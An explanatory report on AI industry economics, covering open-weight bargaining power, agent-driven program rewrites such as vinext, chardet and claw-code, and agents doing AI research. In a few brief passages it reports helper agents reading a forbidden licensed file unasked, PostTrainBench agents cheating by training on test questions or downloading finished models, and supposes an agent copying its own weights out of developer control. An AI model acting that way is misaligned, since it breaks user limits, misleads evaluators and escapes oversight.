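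SpaceX paid about 13 times Cursor's annualized revenue in August and September. It must have expected the business to grow for years, far longer than the few months by which closed models lead open ones. SpaceX was mainly buying the product, its users, the data they generated and the staff who knew how to use that data, rather than a secret frontier model. Anyone could download the base model for Composer, and Cursor rented its other leading models from competitors.

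SpaceX's value is even harder to interpret because it also includes the company's rocket and satellite businesses. Fortune put it at $2.64 trillion in June, just after the company went public. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic are likewise paying for more than the current models. They expect these companies to keep producing better models and to retain customers through tools and services, and they could be right even if every model loses its lead within a few months.

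Open developers can also have high valuations. In July the stock market valued Z.ai, which publishes its best models, at more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. Investors in both open and closed developers seem to expect enormous demand for AI, and that optimism does not show that they trust the barriers around any particular model.

### Bargaining power without switching

A free model can limit what a closed developer charges even if the customer never uses it. In the earlier example, a programming task cost $15 on average with the closed model and $21 with the open one. The closed developer could therefore raise its price by up to $6, from $5 to $11, before the customer had a reason to switch. Without the open model, the customer would have to pay an engineer $50 for every task instead, and the developer could charge up to $40, which is $29 more.

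As the open model improves, the limit falls further. If its success rate rose from 60 to 70 percent, its average cost would be $16, and the closed developer could charge no more than $6. Usage statistics would not change, because the customer would still use the closed model for everything.

Competing closed models can have the same effect on prices, and Claude was probably a better replacement for GPT in Cursor than Composer was. But Anthropic could also withdraw Claude, as it had from Windsurf. Moonshot cannot take back the weights of Kimi K2.5, so if Fireworks stopped hosting Cursor's version, Cursor could move it to other servers.

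Falling back on an open-weight model protects a company only partly, because the company loses whatever the newest closed model does better and still needs chips. SpaceX has plenty of chips. A small company in Windsurf's position could now download Kimi K3.1 Pro the day its supplier stopped serving it, but it would have to rent machines to run the model and persuade its users that it was good enough.

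## AI agents that rebuild programs and help train models

Cursor could manage without OpenAI because other companies had already built substitutes for OpenAI's models. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running commands and checking the results, might let a customer or rival build its own substitute. In 2026, programmers used agents to rewrite several large programs, most of them within days.

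| Program | Who rewrote it | New code | Time | Cost of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chardet | its maintainer | about 4,000 lines | 5 days | unknown |
| Next.js | Cloudflare, a competitor | about 67,000 lines | under a week | $1,100 |
| Claude Code | outside programmers | 48,599 lines | 4 days | unknown |
| Bun | its owner, Anthropic | about 1 million lines | 11 days | $165,000 |
| GitHub Copilot's agent software | its owner, GitHub | over 800,000 lines | 3.5 months | $120,000 |

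### Next.js in a week

Vercel gives away the code for Next.js, a framework for building websites, and earns money by hosting the sites. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, explains that Next.js packages finished sites in an undocumented format suited to Vercel's servers, which made them harder for other companies to host. This gave Vercel an advantage in hosting even though the code was open.

In February 2026 Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager at Cloudflare, used Claude to write vinext, a replacement for Next.js that accepts the same website code but produces standard output. Cloudflare had tried to build a replacement once before and failed. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner says he spent a couple of hours planning the design with Claude and then gave it one task at a time. Claude wrote the code and tests for each task, and if a test failed, it got the error message and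 tried again. The finished project had more than 1,700 small tests and 380 that operate a site in a browser, some of them taken from Next.js's test suite. By the end of the week vinext covered 94 percent of the functions that Next.js offers programmers.

Faulkner thought the project worked because Next.js had thorough documentation and thousands of tests, an existing tool called Vite handled much of the hardest work, and models had only recently become good enough. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Cloudflare Releases Experimental Next.js Alternative Built with AI Assistance* (2026) pointed out that careful documentation and testing make a program easier to clone, which is awkward for Vercel.

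The clone was also less finished than Cloudflare's announcement suggested. Cloudflare said customers were already using it "in production", but the only example was a US government site still in beta. Vercel's chief executive soon announced seven security flaws in vinext, two of them critical, according to Node.js Tech Stack's *Vercel Uncovers 7 Vulnerabilities in Cloudflare’s New Framework*. Vercel criticised the code's quality but not the copying, which Next.js's licence allows.

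Gergely doubts that vinext is enough to make Cloudflare a serious rival to Vercel for hosting these sites. He expects companies in Vercel's position to rely more on their servers and on paid support, neither of which an agent can copy. But Cloudflare published instructions that let a customer's own AI coding tool move a site to vinext, so agents can make switching easier, as well as cloning.

### chardet and its licence

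Chardet is a Python library that works out which character encoding a text file uses. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the Lesser General Public License (LGPL), a "copyleft" licence that lets anyone change the code but requires them to share changed versions on the same terms. In 2015 Python's developers considered adding chardet to the language's standard library, but the licence prevented it.

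Dan Blanchard has maintained the encoding detector chardet since 2012. On 2 March 2026 he released version 7, which he had rewritten with Claude. Its MIT licence lets companies use the code in closed products. Programs that relied on the old version could switch without changes. Blanchard wanted the new version to improve on the old one's answers rather than reproduce them, so he tested it on files whose encoding he knew. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) reports 96.8 percent accuracy on 2,179 files and 41 times the speed of version 6.

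Pilgrim, who had left the public internet in 2011, returned two days after the release to object. He argued that the rewrite was not a clean-room implementation because Blanchard had "ample exposure" to the original code, and that adding "a fancy code generator" gave Blanchard no new rights (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*).

Blanchard admits that his procedure only approximated a clean room. He told Claude to start from an empty folder and not to use LGPL code. But Claude's training data included chardet, and Claude could describe the old design from memory in detail, though with mistakes. Blanchard also had Claude consult a few old files that were mostly or entirely his own work. In a later session, helper agents that Claude had started read a 567-line file from the old version without being asked. Blanchard had written 510 of those lines himself, and Claude had finished the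 part of the program that detects encodings before the agents read the file.

His main defence is that the finished program differs greatly from its predecessor. JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores names and formatting, measured an average similarity of 0.04 percent between versions 6 and 7, while most earlier pairs of successive versions scored above 80 percent. Corbet points out that a low score does not prove the new version is independent, because a translation of chardet into another programming language would also score low, yet most people would consider it derived from the original.

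Blanchard's description of the design is better evidence than the scores that the new program is not a translation of the old one. The old program ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping its own running estimate, and a translation would have kept that arrangement. The new one passes the text through twelve stages in turn, and each either gives an answer or shortens the list of candidates. Under American copyright law, Pilgrim would have to show that protected material from the old version survives in the new one, and a clean room is only a way of proving that it does not. Willison (2026) quotes Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, as seeing no current basis for requiring chardet 7 to stay under the LGPL. The open-source lawyer Heather Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks this is probably right. Pilgrim does not appear to have sued, so no court has tested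 this view.

Meeker and Corbet both think Blanchard would have met less resistance if he had given the new program a different name. He kept the name chardet so that existing users, who download it over 130 million times a month, would get the improvements automatically. He later changed the licence again, to one with no conditions, because it is unclear whether anyone can own the copyright in code that an AI wrote.

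Copyleft licences keep free software free by stopping companies from turning it into closed products. They work only if obeying them is easier than rewriting the code, and Blanchard accepts that cheap rewriting is "genuinely disruptive" to them. Meeker is less worried about sudden change. She argues that a company that rewrites a program to escape its licence has to maintain its own version, which usually costs more than complying. Her argument holds as long as maintenance is expensive, but Gergely expects agents to make that much cheaper too.

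### The leak of Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published a file that exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Heise's *Claude Code Leak* explains that the file was a source map, which lets anyone turn the compiled program back into readable code. The file contained about 512,000 lines of code but no model weights.

After Claude Code leaked, copies spread across GitHub within hours. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic's copyright claims disabled 8,100 repositories, many of them legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had published on purpose. The company soon narrowed its claims to one repository and 96 copies. By then a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had used OpenAI's Codex overnight to rewrite the core of the program in Python. The rewrite became claw-code, which other programmers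 helped turn into a larger version in Rust.

The Rust version had less than a tenth as many lines as the leaked code. The programmers tested it by building an imitation of Anthropic's server and running ten scripted scenarios, such as writing a file or asking the user's permission to run a command. claw-code's *Parity Status* (2026) also reports that the original had 18 modules for handling commands, for instance to catch destructive ones, while the rewrite had one. The rewrite was usable after four days, but it offered much less protection against an agent's mistakes.

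Jenkins calls the project's legal position untested. Jin worked from leaked code without a clean room, which should help Anthropic. But Claude reportedly wrote about 90 percent of Claude Code, so Anthropic might struggle to prove that it owns the copyright in much of what Jin rewrote. Claw-code was still online at the end of April.

Anthropic still controls access to its models, even though it lost control of the tool. The instructions in UltraWorkers' *Claw Code* require users to supply an API key from Anthropic, OpenAI or another developer, so they still pay for every request. But people who like Claude Code can now use a similar tool with another company's model, which makes it easier to leave Claude. Competitors also saw features that Anthropic had not yet released. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) mentions plans for longer autonomous tasks and deeper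 memory. Competitors will still know about these ideas even if a copyright claim gets the code removed from a website.

### What a more thorough rewrite costs

Anthropic and GitHub rewrote their own programs, so their projects are evidence about the time and money a rewrite takes, not about whether a rival could do the same. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes supervising Claude as it moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the Zig language to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines. Anthropic (2026) reports that the new version passed Bun's entire existing test suite before it replaced the old one. The team fixed all nineteen faults that appeared afterwards. Anthropic says a project of this size used to take four years and $3 to $4 million of engineers' time. At GitHub, one engineer backed by a team did most of the work. *The Codebase Rewrite is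 Back*, from the newsletter Engineer's Codex (2026), reports his estimate that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

These two projects cost about 15 to 17 cents per line of code, compared with less than 2 cents for Cloudflare's vinext. Some of the extra money was probably spent on checking. Anthropic recommends having two agents review each piece of new code and a third settle their disagreements. Even at ten times vinext's cost per line, the AI costs much less than the engineers it replaces.

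None of the five cases shows an agent rebuilding a program that it could study only from outside. Chardet and Next.js were open source, Claude Code had leaked, and the other two programs were rewritten by their owners. Gergely suggests that companies could protect themselves by keeping their tests private, as the makers of the SQLite database do with their most thorough tests.

Keeping tests private would slow a rival down, but an agent that can run the original program can write new ones. Mike Krieger of Anthropic used Claude this way when he moved another internal program to a new language. Claude ran seven realistic scenarios on the old and new versions and fixed the new one wherever the results differed. It then designed more tests and ran them for four consecutive nights. Compaq used a similar method when it tested its BIOS against popular applications. But Krieger also had the source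 code, and a rival without it would probably miss rarely used features and could not reach anything that runs only on the owner's servers.

### What agents can replace in a model

To build a model, a developer needs training code, software that makes the chips run efficiently, prepared data, post-training and a lot of compute. Agents are best suited to the first two, which resemble the rewrites above. If a company wants to move its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, an agent can check automatically whether the new version gives the same numbers and how fast it runs. The gains may still be modest. In 2025 Google reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had made one important routine in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1 percent.

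Agents can also filter training texts, write practice problems and grade the answers. Reinforcement learning requires many environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts a task and gets a score. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Nathan Lambert argues that Z.ai's progress owes more to this work than to distillation. GLM-5.3 is GLM-5.2 with much more post-training, and Z.ai attributes the improvement to "more environments, more diverse tasks" and more compute. Lambert has heard that American data companies now sell environments to Chinese developers, perhaps including many that American developers use. A developer trying to catch up can therefore buy some of this material and have agents build more.

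Private data is harder to replace. An agent can invent a conversation between a programmer and an assistant, but it can't recover which suggestions Cursor's users accepted, and a developer with few customers has few such records of its own.

An agent also can't supply compute, so it helps a company less if the company is short of compute. Suppose an experiment takes two days to program and four days to run on a leading company's chips. A rival with a fifth as many chips needs 20 days to run it. If agents cut the programming to half a day, the leader finishes in 4.5 days instead of 6, a saving of 25 percent. The rival finishes in 20.5 days instead of 22, a saving of only 7 percent.

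An agent that could access its own weights might copy them out of its developer's control, which would end the model's secrecy as permanently as if a person had stolen them.

### How well agents do AI research

In a March 2026 test called PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues gave agents a small open-weight model with no post-training. Each agent had ten hours and one Nvidia H100 chip to raise the model's score on one benchmark. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the versions post-trained by the models' developers.

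The developers unsurprisingly won, since they had far more time and compute, but the agents did better on some narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small Gemma models to score 89 percent on a test of using software tools, while Google's own version scored 67 percent. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model. These results are out of date because Anthropic and OpenAI have both released several stronger models since then.

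OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that in October, agents in its own laboratory completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to customers. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so if they chose harder ones as the agents improved, the rise understates the agents' progress.

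Doubling the success rate can much more than double the time saved, because a person has to check the agent's work whether or not it succeeds. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher does the task by hand if the agent fails. Then the average time per task is:

March: 0.5 + (77% × 3) = 2.81 hours

October: 0.5 + (54% × 3) = 2.12 hours

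On these assumptions, the March agents cut the researcher's time by 6 percent and the October agents cut it by 29 percent, almost five times as much.

### Whether this help favours leaders or followers

The owner of the best model can use it first. Lambert thinks OpenAI and Anthropic very probably have much better internal models than Z.ai or Moonshot, because they test a model for months before releasing it. During those months, their researchers can work with agents nobody else has. Epoch AI adds that the richest companies can also run more copies of their best models, so the gap in capability could widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. In April, Epoch thought the effect was noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

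Running that many agents is expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, compared with the roughly $350,000 that Epoch AI estimates a junior researcher there is paid. OpenAI does not have to pay list prices for its own models, but a follower that rents a closed model does. The follower would also risk breaking the ban on using that model to develop a competitor. It can avoid both problems by using an open-weight model, if it has the chips to run one and accepts a somewhat weaker agent.

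Whether such help widens the lag depends on how much of the leader's benefit the follower also gets. Suppose a leader and a follower each advance by one unit of capability a month, and the follower is three units, or three months, behind. If agents make both 20 percent faster, the follower stays three units behind, but the leader now covers three units in two and a half months, so the lag shrinks to two and a half months. If agents make the leader 20 percent faster but the follower only 10 percent faster, the follower is 4.2 units behind after a year, which is a lag of three and a half months. To keep the lag at three months over that year, the follower has to become 15 percent faster, which is three quarters of the leader's gain.

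Whether the follower gets that much depends on how old its agents are. OpenAI's success rate rose by about 3.3 percentage points a month between March and October. In the example of the three-hour task, agents about two months behind OpenAI's would save a researcher three quarters as much time as the newest ones. The follower's lag would narrow if its agents were more recent than that and widen if they were older. I made up the 20 percent and the half hour of checking, so the real threshold could easily be different. A follower short of chips would also gain less from any agent.

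Followers have an advantage of their own in how quickly they release models. Lambert estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, so it can keep training during the months American companies spend on testing. If agents that improve models turn out to need data from real users, companies that release sooner will also start collecting that data sooner.

A leader can keep its agents ahead of its rivals' by holding back its best model for longer, but it loses sales by doing so. Under the invented margins used earlier, three months of exclusive sales are worth $1.5 billion, and each extra month of lag is worth $400 million. A company that kept a model to itself for those three months would therefore have to lengthen the lags of its later models by almost four months in total to make up the loss. It might manage this if the model greatly sped up its research.
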